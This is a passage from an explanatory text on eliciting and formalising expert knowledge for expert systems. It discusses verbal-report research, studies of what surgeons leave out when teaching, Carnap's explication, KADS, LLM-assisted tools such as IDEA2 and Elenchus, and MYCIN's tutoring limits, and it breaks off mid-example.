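| Never put into words | telling at a glance whether pigs are huddling from cold or just sleeping close together | pictures to sort, or cases for the adviser to label |
| Once in words, now automatic | a checklist for inspecting a pen, learned in training and no longer noticed | the training manual, a trainee, or watching the adviser at work |
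| Sayable, but nobody asked | one cold pen usually means a draught | a better question, or a test case with one cold pen |

The last situation is common, according to *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems* by d'Agapeyeff, who worked for a company that sold tools for building such systems. Experts leave out general rules they consider "blindingly obvious", even though the program's users may never have heard of them. In one project, the knowledge engineer first learned that "blue widgets" existed from a chance remark in the last stages.

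An engineer often cannot tell from an expert's answer whether the expert is unable to give a reason or has left it out. Shadbolt reports that experts give replies such as "It is obviously the right thing to do" about decisions that draw on a great deal of remembered experience. Someone who knows the reason but thinks it too obvious to mention could give the same reply.

### Which steps a person can report

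In *Verbal Reports as Data*, the psychologists Ericsson and Simon (1980) propose that people can report only the parts of their thinking that have entered short-term memory, which holds the items a person is attending to, perhaps four at a time. People can report what is there now, or what was there earlier if they stored it and can retrieve it.

An adult who adds 3 and 4 remembers that the answer is 7, so there are no intermediate steps to report. Multiplying 17 by 45 takes longer because the person first multiplies 45 by 7, carrying a 3 and reaching 315, then adds 450 to get 765. Each of these numbers is briefly in short-term memory, so somebody thinking aloud can say it.

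Practice moves a task from the second type towards the first. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a computer program, which typically makes it about ten times faster but hides its intermediate results. A novice may therefore be able to report steps that an expert cannot. Even without special training, recognition also gives only the result, without intermediate steps, because it takes just 50 to 100 milliseconds.

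Experiments support this part of the argument. In a 1935 study by Rees and Israel, people solved a long series of anagrams whose letters were all scrambled in the same way. They came to prefer solutions that fitted the pattern but did not report noticing it. When the scrambling was more complicated, they did notice. In 1966, Dean and Martin found that people who had learned pairs of items often reported using a linking word to remember them, but those who practised for ten extra trials reported fewer links.

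Asking for an explanation can also change how experts work. In an experiment by Baranowski, clinical psychologists judged two series of cases. Those who had to explain their judgements during the second series took two or three times as long as those who worked silently. They also seem to have weighed the evidence differently, so even accurate explanations would describe a different way of judging from the one they used when working silently.

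### The dispute over people's reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that when people cannot report a step in their reasoning, they often give a wrong answer without realising it, rather than saying that they don't know.

In a 1931 experiment, Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person holding one to reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When people were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. They then typically found the solution within 45 seconds, which was to tie a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third said the hint had helped. Some people also saw a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, before the real one. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had played any part.

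In one of Nisbett and Wilson's own experiments, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, almost all denied that it had affected their choice.

Their explanation is that people answer "why" questions by working out a plausible cause. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a job application and rated the applicant on four qualities. The researchers varied five details, including her academic record, her looks and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. The readers then said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who had not read the application, estimated how such details would affect ratings.

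| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with the actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were right about intelligence, where most people know what ought to matter, but had almost no idea about the other three. In every case the outsiders gave much the same answers. But each correlation compares group averages for only five details, and two groups can reach similar answers in different ways. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), a critique, objects that using outsiders this way confounds the test. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that their experiments do not show that people can never report such influences accurately.

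Nisbett and Wilson discuss studies in which clinical psychologists and stockbrokers stated how much weight they gave to each piece of evidence, while researchers estimated the actual weights from the experts' judgements. The two sets of weights partly agreed but differed seriously. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that the experts were remembering what their training had taught them about the proper weights. If so, an engineer who asks experts for their reasons may learn what they were taught rather than how they actually judge. This would also help explain how people who knew nothing about a subject could build plausible knowledge bases in the 1990 study by Burton and colleagues.

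### What Ericsson and Simon replied

Ericsson and Simon accepted most of these findings but thought they came from asking the wrong questions. Participants could not remember why they had chosen differently from people in another experimental group, because they had never made that comparison. Other questions were hypothetical, came too late or were easy to answer by guessing. Reports are much more reliable when people say what they are thinking as they work, or recall a specific case immediately afterwards.

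Some of the evidence for this comes from card-sorting experiments in which people stated a rule and then placed a card. Dulany and O'Connell found that the card went where the person had said it would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. They also explained an earlier result that seemed to show people knowing more than they could say. In that experiment, people placed cards correctly on 71.8 per cent of trials but stated a correct rule on only 48.4 per cent. There were two piles, however, so somebody who did not know the rule would still be right half the time. If *k* is the share of trials on which people knew the answer:

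```
k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.718
k             = 0.436
```

People therefore knew the answer on about 44 per cent of trials, slightly less than the share on which they stated the rule, so what had looked like unspoken knowledge was lucky guessing.

Ericsson and Simon's advice works only if thinking aloud does not disturb the task. *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke during a task with people who did it silently. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03), although it tended to make people slower. Asking people to describe or explain what they were doing improved their performance, so it changed how they did the task. The near-zero average for thinking aloud does not rule out harm to particular skills, such as driving.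 It also does not show that the reports are complete, since people could perform normally and still not mention any automatic steps.

Two standard questions in the structured interview, "Why would you do that?" and "What if it were not the case that...?", ask for the explanations and hypothetical answers that Ericsson and Simon distrust. But Ericsson and Simon want to know what somebody actually thought, while a knowledge engineer wants rules that give the right answers. A geologist can work out a correct rule on the spot without ever having used it. The engineer should treat such a rule as a proposal and test it on cases, not assume that it describes how the geologist works.

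### Learning to run a sugar factory

Some skills may never pass through words at all. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, tested this with computer simulations, including a sugar factory. On each turn, the participant chose the number of workers and tried to bring output to 9,000 tons. With workers counted in hundreds and output in thousands of tons, the computer used this equation:

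```
new output = 2 × workers − previous output + (−1, 0 or 1 at random)
```

The system is harder to understand than it looks. Leaving aside the random part, suppose output is 6,000 tons and the participant hires 900 workers. Output rises to 12,000 tons, because 2 × 9 − 6 = 12. If the participant keeps 900 workers, output falls back to 6,000 tons, because 2 × 9 − 12 = 6.

Berry and Broadbent found that practice made people better at controlling such systems but no better at answering written questions about them. Verbal instruction improved people's answers but not their control, unless they also had to talk while doing the task.

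This looks like knowledge that people can use but not state, although the type of question may also explain the poor answers. The questions came after the task and were about how the system worked in general, and Ericsson and Simon would expect people to answer such questions badly. A simpler possibility is that participants had less chance to learn some of the answers, because someone who soon learns to hold output near 9,000 tons rarely sees what happens at 3,000. *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?* (1997) notes that many studies have found similar gaps between skill and report, but also discusses how hard it is to establish whether knowledge is explicit. The participants had also practised for one session, and their knowledge had never been in words, whereas most of a physician's or a geologist's knowledge has been.

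### What surgeons leave out when they teach

Researchers can count what surgeons leave out when they teach procedures they have performed many times. For *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Reveal the Instructional Limitations of Experts in the Teaching of Procedural Skills*, Sullivan, Yates and colleagues (2014) filmed three surgeons teaching an emergency operation to open an airway through the front of the neck. They also interviewed these surgeons and three others using cognitive task analysis, in which the interviewer goes through a task step by step and asks about each action and decision. They then compared the lessons with a reference list of 46 items.

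| Type of item | Number on the list | Average share left out of the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 73% |

Even when the surgeons mentioned an action, they usually didn't explain how to do it. They explained this for only 13 per cent of the actions on the list.

Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, found similar omissions for a different operation, which restores blood flow through a damaged artery in the thigh. Four trauma surgeons described it from memory alone, and five described it with instruments and visual aids to hand. Those working from memory alone left out nearly 70 per cent of the necessary decisions. The step-by-step interview produced a much fuller account, but only one surgeon was interviewed this way, so this result is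 a weak basis for comparing methods.

Surgeons had put every item on the reference list into words, although these results are often taken as evidence that experts cannot report what has become automatic. In the interviews of the 2014 study, the average surgeon mentioned 20 of the 46 items without prompting and 31 with it. That surgeon could therefore describe at least 11 of the 26 items first left out, but had not thought to mention them. The other 15 may have been automatic for that surgeon, or the surgeon may have done the operation differently. The list cannot include anything that no surgeon could say, so these studies cannot measure how much such knowledge there is. They do show that an engineer can learn much more by asking about each decision, and that a fluent explanation can leave out a lot.

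### Rules from an expert and rules from cases

Another way around the problem is to collect an expert's decisions and have a program find rules that fit them. In *Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples*, Michalski and Chilausky (1980) compared this with ordinary elicitation for diagnosing 15 soybean diseases from 35 descriptors, such as the time of year and the condition of the leaves. One set of rules came from a plant pathologist, and a program called AQ11 produced the other from 290 diagnosed cases. Michalski and Chilausky then tested both sets on 340 further cases.

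| Source of the rules | Correct first diagnoses | Share of 340 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Plant pathologist | 244 | 71.8% |
| AQ11 | 332 | 97.6% |

The difference is large, but the comparison favoured the program. It was trained on 290 cases from the same collection as the test cases, so it could pick up any peculiarities they shared, while the pathologist had to state general rules. Normally, an engineer would have run those rules on the 290 cases and taken the errors back to the pathologist, as MYCIN's builders did after every change. A fairer test would have allowed this before the final comparison.

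The program also depended on elicitation, because people who knew about soybeans had chosen the descriptors and supplied the diagnoses. AQ11 could not have found a rule about a symptom that nobody had recorded. The experiment did not measure how well the pathologist would have diagnosed the same cases, so the 71.8 per cent figure cannot show how much was lost between the expert and the rules. The experiment does show that an expert's first statement of the rules can be much worse than rules drawn from cases described in the same vocabulary. The comparison is difficult to repeat because the publicly available soybean files differ from the data in the 1980 paper, as a correspondent explained in *Soybean Disease Diagnosis* (1992).

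### Justifications, settings and probabilities

Experts add things as well as leaving them out. Shadbolt says that knowledge engineers commonly get a valid decision from an expert, followed by a spurious account of how the expert reached it. d'Agapeyeff describes family doctors who, with a queue in the waiting room, quickly settle on a diagnosis from a few signs and then check whether it fits. They may be reluctant to admit this because it is not the approved method. If they describe the approved method instead, the engineer records a rule that they do not follow. Compton and Jansen, who maintained a medical expert system, went further and argued that experts' reasons are always justifications for a particular context.

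The setting of an interview can also affect what experts remember. People recall information best in the context in which they learned it, so an expert in a meeting room may forget something that would be obvious at work. d'Agapeyeff's remedy is to get a rough program running early and let the expert correct it. When a new combination of facts makes the program go wrong, the expert may state, "without apparent thought", a rule involving factors the engineer has never heard of. The engineer does not always have to go to the workplace, however, as Ericsson and Simon report in a later paper that researchers have reproduced many everyday skills in the laboratory by choosing representative tasks.

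Experts find it difficult to estimate probabilities, even when they remember everything relevant. Shadbolt gives the example of a rule that if a car's engine will not turn over and its lights do not come on, the battery is flat with probability *X*. It is hard to say whether *X* should be 0.79, 0.9 or 0.95, and even expert physicians cannot accurately estimate such figures in their own field. People tend to stay close to their first guess, favour the ends and middle of the scale, and give too little weight to how common something is.

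The last of these errors can be large. Suppose 20 out of every 100 broken-down cars have a flat battery, and 19 of those 20 show both signs. A mechanic who thinks only of the cars with flat batteries might answer 0.95. But if 8 of the other 80 cars also show both signs, 19 of the 27 cars with the signs have a flat battery, and *X* is about 0.70. Many engineers avoid asking for such numbers, although MYCIN's rules relied on experts' estimates, expressed as certainty factors.

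### The practitioners' objection

d'Agapeyeff thought that researchers had exaggerated the whole problem. Elicitation may be fairly simple, rather difficult or virtually impossible, "depending on the expert and the expertise". By his account, his company had experience of some 2,000 knowledge bases, and experts who were inarticulate or quickly bored were very rare. A willing expert with good prompting "will exhaust any knowledge engineer". In an early experiment, 18 family doctors spent a weekend writing down how they diagnosed four routine conditions, and managed to agree on draft knowledge bases. A Finnish bank had a system of about 3,000 rules for advising on loans to farmers.

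This experience is hard to reconcile with the idea that experts have no rules to give, but d'Agapeyeff was selling the tools and describes the evidence as mainly anecdotal. The doctors' knowledge bases were far from complete. His company also advised clients to start with tasks that were not too big or complex, and to change a project's scope if the know-how proved too intangible to program. Successes under those conditions show that many useful tasks are suitable for elicitation, but not that elicitation captures most of what an expert knows. D'Agapeyeff concedes that the knowledge his company had elicited was inferior in quality and quantity to what a single expert knows.

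The choice of expert also matters. Shadbolt describes three types: "academics", who have well-organised knowledge and enjoy explaining it but may be remote from everyday problems; "practitioners", who solve those problems all day, often with little theory; and "samurai", pure performers who are likely to answer a question by demonstrating the task. The expert who is easiest to interview may therefore give the account furthest from the work. d'Agapeyeff passes on an example from Britain's National Coal Board. People with long experience down a mine take extreme care to keep dirt out of a machine's control units while looking for a fault, because opening a unit can mean taking the entire machine out of the mine for cleaning. Managers are quite likely to recommend an expert at head office, who may not think to mention this precaution.

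## Explication: from transcripts to defined concepts and reasoning steps

A transcript is too imprecise to program from, even if the engineer chose the right expert and asked good questions. When the livestock adviser said "if they're all huddled up", "all" could have meant every animal in a pen or every pen in the barn, and the phrase doesn't specify how closely the animals have to lie. Explication settles such points in a form the adviser can read and object to.

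A good transcriber leaves "huddled" as vague as the adviser left it. An explanation gives a reason, for example that pigs lose less heat when they lie together, but a farmer who understands the reason may still not know whether six pigs in a corner count as huddled. A programmer who has to decide what "huddled" means while writing code is still doing explication, but without the adviser there to check the definition.

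### Carnap's criteria and the cold barn

Philosophers use "explication" in a narrower sense that comes from Rudolf Carnap's *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). Carnap meant replacing an inexact concept, the explicandum, with a more exact one, the explicatum. In a passage that De Benedetto (2023) quotes, Carnap adds that informal explanations and examples should first make the explicandum as clear as possible.

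The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives "planet" as an example. Astronomers had no binding definition until 2006, when the International Astronomical Union required a planet to orbit the Sun, be nearly round under its own gravity and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Of the nine recognised planets, only Pluto lost its status.

Carnap judged an explicatum by four criteria:

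- *Similarity*: it should serve the intended uses of the old concept, though it need not cover exactly the same things. Biologists stopped counting whales as fish.
- *Exactness*: it should have clear rules of use.
- *Fruitfulness*: it should support useful general statements.
- *Simplicity*: it should be as simple as the other three criteria allow.

All four are matters of degree, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* points out that on this account no explicatum is the "correct" one.

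Suppose the knowledge engineer has to replace the adviser's "too cold" and considers three definitions, with invented figures.

| Definition of "too cold" | Similarity | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The animals look cold | high | low | low, because farmers would apply it differently | high |
| The air is below 15 °C | low, because animals on dry bedding may be comfortable | high | low, because it cannot single out one draughty pen | high |
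| At least half the animals in a pen lie pressed together, and some are shivering | fairly high | fairly high | high, because the heating and draught rules can both use it | moderate |

Carnap's criteria favour the third definition. The definition in degrees is about the wrong thing, but the criteria also explain its appeal. It is the most exact of the three, and Carnap observed that science has often moved from "warm" to "warmer than" to a temperature in degrees. "Pressed together" is still a little vague, which does not matter if farmers can answer the question reliably.

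Carnap's account fits less well on how far the new concept may depart from the old one. He allowed considerable differences if they served science, and biologists could tell one another about the change to "fish". A farmer using the program has never met the adviser and will understand "huddling" in the everyday sense. If the engineer's definition differs from that sense, the program's question has to state the definition.

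A stricter test comes from the philosopher Arne Naess, whose idea of precision Carnap liked. Roughly, a new expression is more precise than an old one if it allows only some of the old one's interpretations and adds none. "Lying pressed together" passes this test because it is one of the things "huddled up" could already mean. "Below 15 °C" adds a new interpretation, since the adviser never meant the temperature of the air. An engineer can use the test to check whether a new wording has made a concept more precise or changed its meaning.

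Peter Strawson objected that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one to solve a philosophical problem is "to change the subject". Carnap replied that many such problems came from imprecise language and would disappear in a better one. That reply does not help a knowledge engineer, because the animals are still cold whatever term is used. For the engineer, the new concept must meet a minimum standard of similarity to the original, however exact it is.

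Carnap also replaced concepts one at a time, whereas an engineer has to work out how the concepts connect and in what order the expert uses them.

### Marking up a transcript

Suppose a doctor says of a patient, "She's forty-one, so that's a high fever. Usually that's an infection, and with the aches, in January, I'd say flu." The engineer labels what each phrase in the transcript contributes and writes down a question wherever the wording allows more than one interpretation.

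| Words | Kind | Entry | Question for the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She's forty-one" | concept and value | body temperature is 41 °C | Is that her temperature or her age? |
| "so that's a high fever" | reasoning step | 41 °C counts as a high fever | Where does "high" begin? Is it the same for children? |
| "Usually that's an infection" | relation | a high fever suggests an infection | What else could it be? |
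| "with the aches, in January" | conditions | muscle aches; influenza season | Do you need both? |
| "I'd say flu" | conclusion | influenza, a kind of infection | What would change your mind? |

When asked about "usually", the doctor might mention heatstroke, which can also produce a temperature of 41 °C but is not an infection. The doctor never said that influenza is a kind of infection, because both the doctor and the engineer knew it. The engineer has to add such statements but should label them as additions, so that the doctor can check them separately.

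If the engineer writes the entries in ordinary prose, as in MIKE's structure model, the doctor can correct them without learning a notation.

### The knowledge level

Allen Newell, a pioneer of AI research, offered a way to decide what belongs in such a description. In a 1982 paper, he proposed describing a system at the "knowledge level", by its knowledge and goals, without saying how it stores or processes that knowledge. Murdock (1997) summarises the central distinction as the difference between the content of information and its form and means of access. Behaviour at the knowledge level follows from the principle of rationality that a system will choose an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals.

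"Influenza is common in January" belongs in the explication of the doctor's remark. The engineer decides later whether the program will store it as a rule, a table or a probability. As a practical check, the engineer can ask whether a note would stay the same in another programming language.

The principle of rationality assumes that people use everything they know, but a tired doctor may know about heatstroke and not think of it. A knowledge-level description therefore shows what would justify the doctor's decision, which may not be how the doctor reached it. The description would also be the same for two doctors with the same knowledge and goals, even if they ask their questions in a different order.

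### Heuristic classification

William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN's successors, found a way to describe the steps too without going into code. Clancey compared early expert systems that did different jobs in different programming notations and found the same pattern of reasoning in many of them, which he called heuristic classification. It has three steps, which Studer, Benjamins and Fensel illustrate with a fever in a survey that is also titled *Knowledge Engineering*:

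```
41 °C  --abstract-->  high temperature  --match-->  infection  --refine-->  influenza
```

The program *abstracts* when it turns a measurement into a more general description. It *matches* when it links that description to a broad class of solutions, and *refines* when it chooses a specific solution from that class. The four items in the diagram have the roles of observable, abstract observable, solution abstraction and solution.

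Each step relies on a different kind of knowledge. Abstraction needs a threshold, and matching needs an association that usually holds. Refinement needs a list of infections and the signs that distinguish them, such as the aches and the season. Separating the steps makes a mistake easier to locate. If the patient has heatstroke, "high temperature" is right but the match is wrong. If she has malaria, the match is also right and the mistake is in the refinement. A single rule from "41 °C, aches, January" to "influenza" would give the same wrong answer in both cases without showing which step failed.

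The engineer can also use the pattern to decide what to ask next. The doctor mentioned only one infection, so the engineer has to ask for others before there is anything to choose between in the refinement step. But relying on a pattern can lead the engineer to overlook knowledge that doesn't fit it. If the doctor had said, "I'd take her temperature again first", the remark would fit none of the four roles, and a hurried engineer might leave it out.

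Other tasks need other patterns. Designing a lift, for example, means proposing a value, checking it against the constraints and fixing any violation. A tool called SALT asked experts for each kind of knowledge on a form. One completed form covers the space beside a lift's doors when they open at the centre:

```
space on each side = (platform width − opening width) / 2
```

The form also records the reason, which is that such doors look best when centred on the platform. An engineer who later wants to move the doors can see that the rule is there for appearance, not safety. However, Studer and colleagues warn that nobody had a well-defined list of features for deciding which pattern suits a task, so a knowledge engineer can force an expert's knowledge into the wrong pattern.

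### The layers of KADS

KADS, a method for building knowledge-based systems, and its successor CommonKADS give each kind of knowledge a separate place. CommonKADS uses six models, which cover the organisation, its tasks, the people and programs involved, their communication, the expertise and the design. The expertise model has three layers, which the fever case would fill like this:

| Layer | What it contains | Fever case |
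|---|---|---|
| Domain | concepts and facts of the subject | 41 °C is a high temperature; influenza is an infection |
| Inference | reasoning steps and the roles that facts play in them | patient data serve as observables for "abstract" |
| Task | goals and the order of the steps | find a cause for the symptoms: abstract, match, then refine |

Advice such as "consider common causes first" belongs in the task layer. Clancey criticised MYCIN's rules partly because they mixed such strategy with medical facts. If the layers are separate, a doctor can change the strategy without changing the facts, and another program can reuse the facts for a different purpose, such as teaching.

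Researchers disagree about how far such reuse can go. Those who built systems from ready-made "generic tasks" held that the use of knowledge completely determines its structure, while CommonKADS assumes a weaker dependence. The fever case suggests that structure depends at least partly on use. A doctor diagnosing influenza needs to know how it differs from other infections, whereas a ward manager deciding whom to isolate needs to know how it spreads, and might group it with quite different diseases. An engineer who defines the concepts before knowing the task may therefore define them in a way that doesn't suit it.

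### Competency questions, and a system that drafts them

Competency questions make a knowledge base's purpose explicit by setting out, in ordinary language, what it must be able to answer. Engineers agree on them with the expert beforehand and later turn them into queries to test the result. For the barn, one might be "What should a farmer do if only one pen shows signs of cold?" The two-rule program can't answer this, which shows that the advice about draughts is missing. Such gaps are found only if somebody thinks to ask the relevant question, and engineers may not notice a wrong answer unless the expert has also given the right one.

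Domain experts often struggle to write these questions, and engineers lack the domain knowledge to write them. *IDEA2* (Watkiss-Leek, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that uses a language model to draft questions from documents such as user stories or data standards. Each question is meant to cover one requirement and refer to kinds of thing rather than individuals, so a question about the genres and styles of "Penny Lane" becomes two questions about musical works. Experts vote on each draft and comment on it. If rejections equal or outnumber acceptances, the model rewrites the question using the comments, and the experts vote again.

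Watkiss-Leek and colleagues tried the whole process on AnIML, a standard for recording laboratory data, with four experts from Unilever.

| Round | Questions reviewed | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 98 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |

The experts therefore eventually accepted 102 of the 103 questions. The published "final acceptance rate" of 92.7 per cent is lower because it is 102 divided by all 110 reviews, which count each rewritten question again.

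The experts agreed with one another on 89.8 per cent of votes, but 93.4 per cent of all votes were acceptances, so even people voting at random in those proportions would agree most of the time:

```
agreement by chance      =  0.934² + 0.066²                  ≈  0.877
agreement beyond chance  =  (0.898 − 0.877) / (1 − 0.877)    ≈  0.17
```

Watkiss-Leek and colleagues report agreement of about 0.18 on the standard measures, where 1 is perfect. Other measures, designed for such lopsided votes, give 0.80 and 0.88. With so few rejections, the votes provide little evidence about whether the experts would reject the same bad questions.

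A second trial used 23 questions about museum collections that reviewers had rejected in an earlier study. Three experts accepted 16 of them after one rewrite and six of the remaining seven after a second. The trial did not include the original wording as a control, so this panel might have accepted some of the 23 without a rewrite.

Acceptance of the drafted questions also doesn't show whether any are missing. The AnIML questions came from the standard's specification, so they mostly ask about what it already covers. Experts could add their own questions, but a long list of sensible drafts may not encourage them to look for gaps. The study did not compare IDEA2 with experts and engineers writing questions without it, so the claim that IDEA2 speeds up the work is untested.

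Rewording a question can change what information is needed to answer it. The experts rejected "What result blueprints are defined for a technique?" as ambiguous and accepted "What are the names of the result definitions specified by a technique?" The new question is clearer, but a knowledge base that stored only the names of the definitions would be able to answer it.

### From a mental picture to a graph

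Experts may find it hard to turn what they know about a quantity into a number or a curve straight away. Ford and Sterman (1997), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation to Improve Mental and Formal Models*, broke this process into small steps for a team developing a computer chip. They were building a simulation and needed to know how much of one phase of the work people can do when a given share of the previous phase is finished.

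Each expert worked alone and described the same relationship in four ways:

1. They pictured the work being done.
2. They told themselves the story of what happens and made notes.
3. They wrote down "anchor points", which are values they were confident about, with a reason for each.
4. They plotted those points and drew a curve through them.

The group then compared the curves without having to agree on one. Seven workshops of about 45 minutes each produced 23 estimates of seven relationships.

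The experts' numerical estimates showed disagreements that might have stayed hidden behind a statement they could all have accepted, such as "design can begin before the product is fully defined". The product architect estimated that designers could do 40 per cent of their work once they had 10 per cent of the definition, and 85 per cent once they had 60 per cent. Another expert estimated 20 per cent with 10 per cent of the definition, and only 50 per cent with 70 per cent. The marketing representative's and the designer's estimates were more than 50 percentage points apart for most of the phase, and discussing the gap helped the two groups understand their earlier conflicts.

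Drawing also exposed a mistake by one process engineer. On graphs for a single phase, the vertical axis showed work "completed or available", which can never be less than the work already completed. Part of the engineer's first curve fell below that amount, and the engineer redrew it.

Ford and Sterman argue that several small changes of format lose less information than one large one. Their workshops show that the method can expose errors and disagreements, but they did not compare its information loss with that of other methods or of simply asking people to draw the curve. A single curve can also look more certain than the expert is. Ford and Sterman partly dealt with this by using the spread between experts to choose the range of values to try in the simulation.

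### Transfer or modelling

One participant could not form a useful picture of the work until the facilitator broke the work into units by asking questions. The participant then produced a curve. Researchers have long disagreed about whether such a curve was already in the expert's head.

In the early 1980s, most developers thought of knowledge acquisition as *transfer*, in which the engineer collects the expert's knowledge and puts it into the machine. The best argument for this view is that experts can correct an engineer. An adviser who says "No, I meant every pen" is comparing the notes with something they already knew. The surgeons who described 11 more items when prompted also seem to have known them all along.

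The *modelling* view is that the expert and engineer build a new model together. Gaines writes in *Modeling Practical Reasoning* that the model "may never have previously existed", and that introspection is one way of constructing it rather than of observing a finished version. Until somebody asked, the adviser probably had no view on whether half the animals must be huddling. The negligence project also fits this view, because its engineer and expert started with different structures in mind.

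The two views lead to different expectations about errors.

| | Transfer | Modelling |
|---|---|---|
| An error is | a difference from what the expert knows | a poor fit to the cases or the purpose |
| Two careful engineers with the same expert | should reach the same result | may build different models that both work |
| The expert's approval | is strong evidence | needs support from new cases |
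| The work is finished when | the expert has nothing to add | the model is good enough for its purpose |

Gaines predicts, more specifically, that experts' practical knowledge will consist of isolated rules, many of them about what to avoid. The miners' care to keep dirt out of control units is a good example. Gaines reasons that experts mostly try to control situations, often with little information, and that this may not require a model of how things work. Somebody can jiggle a key into a lock without understanding the lock, as long as they know which actions would do serious damage. If Gaines is right, an engineer who arranges such rules into a tidy theory adds a structure that the expert never used. However, the prediction is based on reasoning about control systems, not on a count of real experts' rules.

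By the late 1990s, Studer and colleagues reported a consensus in favour of modelling. They say the field changed its view because large rule bases had proved hard to maintain and because experts rely heavily on tacit knowledge. The maintenance problem is weak evidence for modelling, because it came largely from mixing different kinds of knowledge in one notation, and these could also be separated under the transfer view. The reliance on tacit knowledge is better evidence, but it applies only to the knowledge that experts cannot state.

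In the study by Schweickert and colleagues, two knowledge engineers did not always find the same rules in a transcript. This does not settle the matter either, because they may have built different models, or one of them may have missed something. A better test would be to give one expert's transcripts to two engineers and show the expert both results. If the expert recognises only one as what they meant, that favours transfer. If the expert accepts both, even though the two give different answers to new cases, that favours modelling.

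Whether explication records existing knowledge or creates something new probably depends on the statement. The adviser could already say that "one cold pen usually means a draught", but the exact boundary of "huddling" had to be created. The engineer should therefore test that boundary on animals the adviser has judged, as well as asking the adviser to approve the notes.

### A knowledge base built from challenges

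In *Elenchus*, Allen (2026) takes the modelling view further and argues that knowledge is not determinate until people express and negotiate it. In the system of the same name, an expert states what they are committed to and what they deny. A language model looks for "tensions", which are combinations of these statements that seem incompatible. The expert can withdraw a statement, refine it or reject the tension. If the expert accepts the tension, the system records the inference behind it, and these inferences become the knowledge base.

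Allen argues that a mistaken challenge only wastes a turn, because nothing enters the knowledge base without the expert's agreement. This relies on experts noticing the mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson found that people readily produce plausible reasons when asked, and an expert might likewise accept a mistaken challenge because it sounds plausible.

Allen tried the system on 350 words from PROV-O, a web standard for recording where data came from. The expert had co-edited the family of specifications that includes PROV-O. The model extracted ten commitments and raised seven challenges. For example, the text describes an activity as something that occurs over time, and one challenge concerned things that happen in an instant. The expert replied that activities have duration but events are instantaneous. The session ended with 19 commitments and nine inferences.

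Six of the seven challenges matched design issues that Moreau and colleagues had reconstructed from the standard's history, which included 8,820 emails and 152 teleconferences. The language model was evidently good at finding where a short text was underspecified. But the expert already knew the debates, and the model's training data may have included them. Allen describes the case as an illustration and leaves comparisons with other experts and methods to future work. The expert withdrew one commitment during the session after remembering that another document went further. That looks more like recalling knowledge than constructing it, despite the theory behind the system.

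Allen then ran an automated reasoner on the result. In one example, the core idea of an "entity" led to a view about how to tell entities apart, and that view led to the need for the standard's expanded vocabulary, but the core idea did not lead directly to that need. Allen takes this gap to reflect the designers' decision to keep a small core separate from its extensions. However, the knowledge base contains only the inferences that the expert accepted, plus trivial ones in which the same statement is both asserted and denied. The direct link is missing because nobody entered it, and the reasoner would return the same result whether the expert had rejected the link or never considered it.

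## How explication loses reasons, conditions and disagreements

MYCIN's knowledge base also lacked connections that its experts could have supplied. These gaps hardly mattered when the program was identifying likely organisms and recommending drugs, which it did well in several formal evaluations. They became obvious when Clancey, who had joined the project in 1975, tried to use the same rules to teach medical students.

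### A tutor built on MYCIN's rules

Clancey's tutoring program, GUIDON, was running by early 1979. A student worked through a patient's case, asking for data and proposing diagnoses, and GUIDON compared the student's answers with MYCIN's. The roughly 200 tutoring rules that governed the conversation contained no medical knowledge, so GUIDON could discuss any case that MYCIN could solve. After about an hour of changes, it could also teach structural analysis from another system's knowledge base. Clancey explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the aim was to "transfer back" to students what the experts had put into the rules.

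When MYCIN prompted a physician for information, typing WHY displayed the rule that required it. Typing WHY again displayed the goal behind that rule. Neither response gave a reason for believing the rule, because the knowledge base did not contain one. Students needed that reason, though experienced physicians could often do without it.

*From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (Clancey, 1986) describes a session that went wrong for a different reason. A student suggested that a 34-year-old patient's infection might be due to *Neisseria*, a bacterium that causes meningitis, and gave the patient's age as evidence. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for *Neisseria*. Yet one of MYCIN's rules named *Neisseria* as a possible cause in patients aged 15 to 55.

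That rule had other conditions, which MYCIN had not yet established. MYCIN had to confirm an infection, then meningitis, then bacterial meningitis before it could conclude anything about organisms, whereas the student had jumped to a reasonable hypothesis from partial information. GUIDON could not distinguish the patient's age, which was the actual evidence in the rule, from the other conditions, which only described when to use it.

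### The tetracycline rule

One of MYCIN's simplest rules concerned an antibiotic:

```
IF   the patient is less than 8 years old
THEN don't prescribe tetracycline
```

Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls writing an essay in April 1975 about why this rule was so difficult to understand. He knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct. The missing explanation is a chain of causes and a judgement:

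1. A young child takes tetracycline.
2. The drug binds to the child's growing bones and teeth, a process called chelation.
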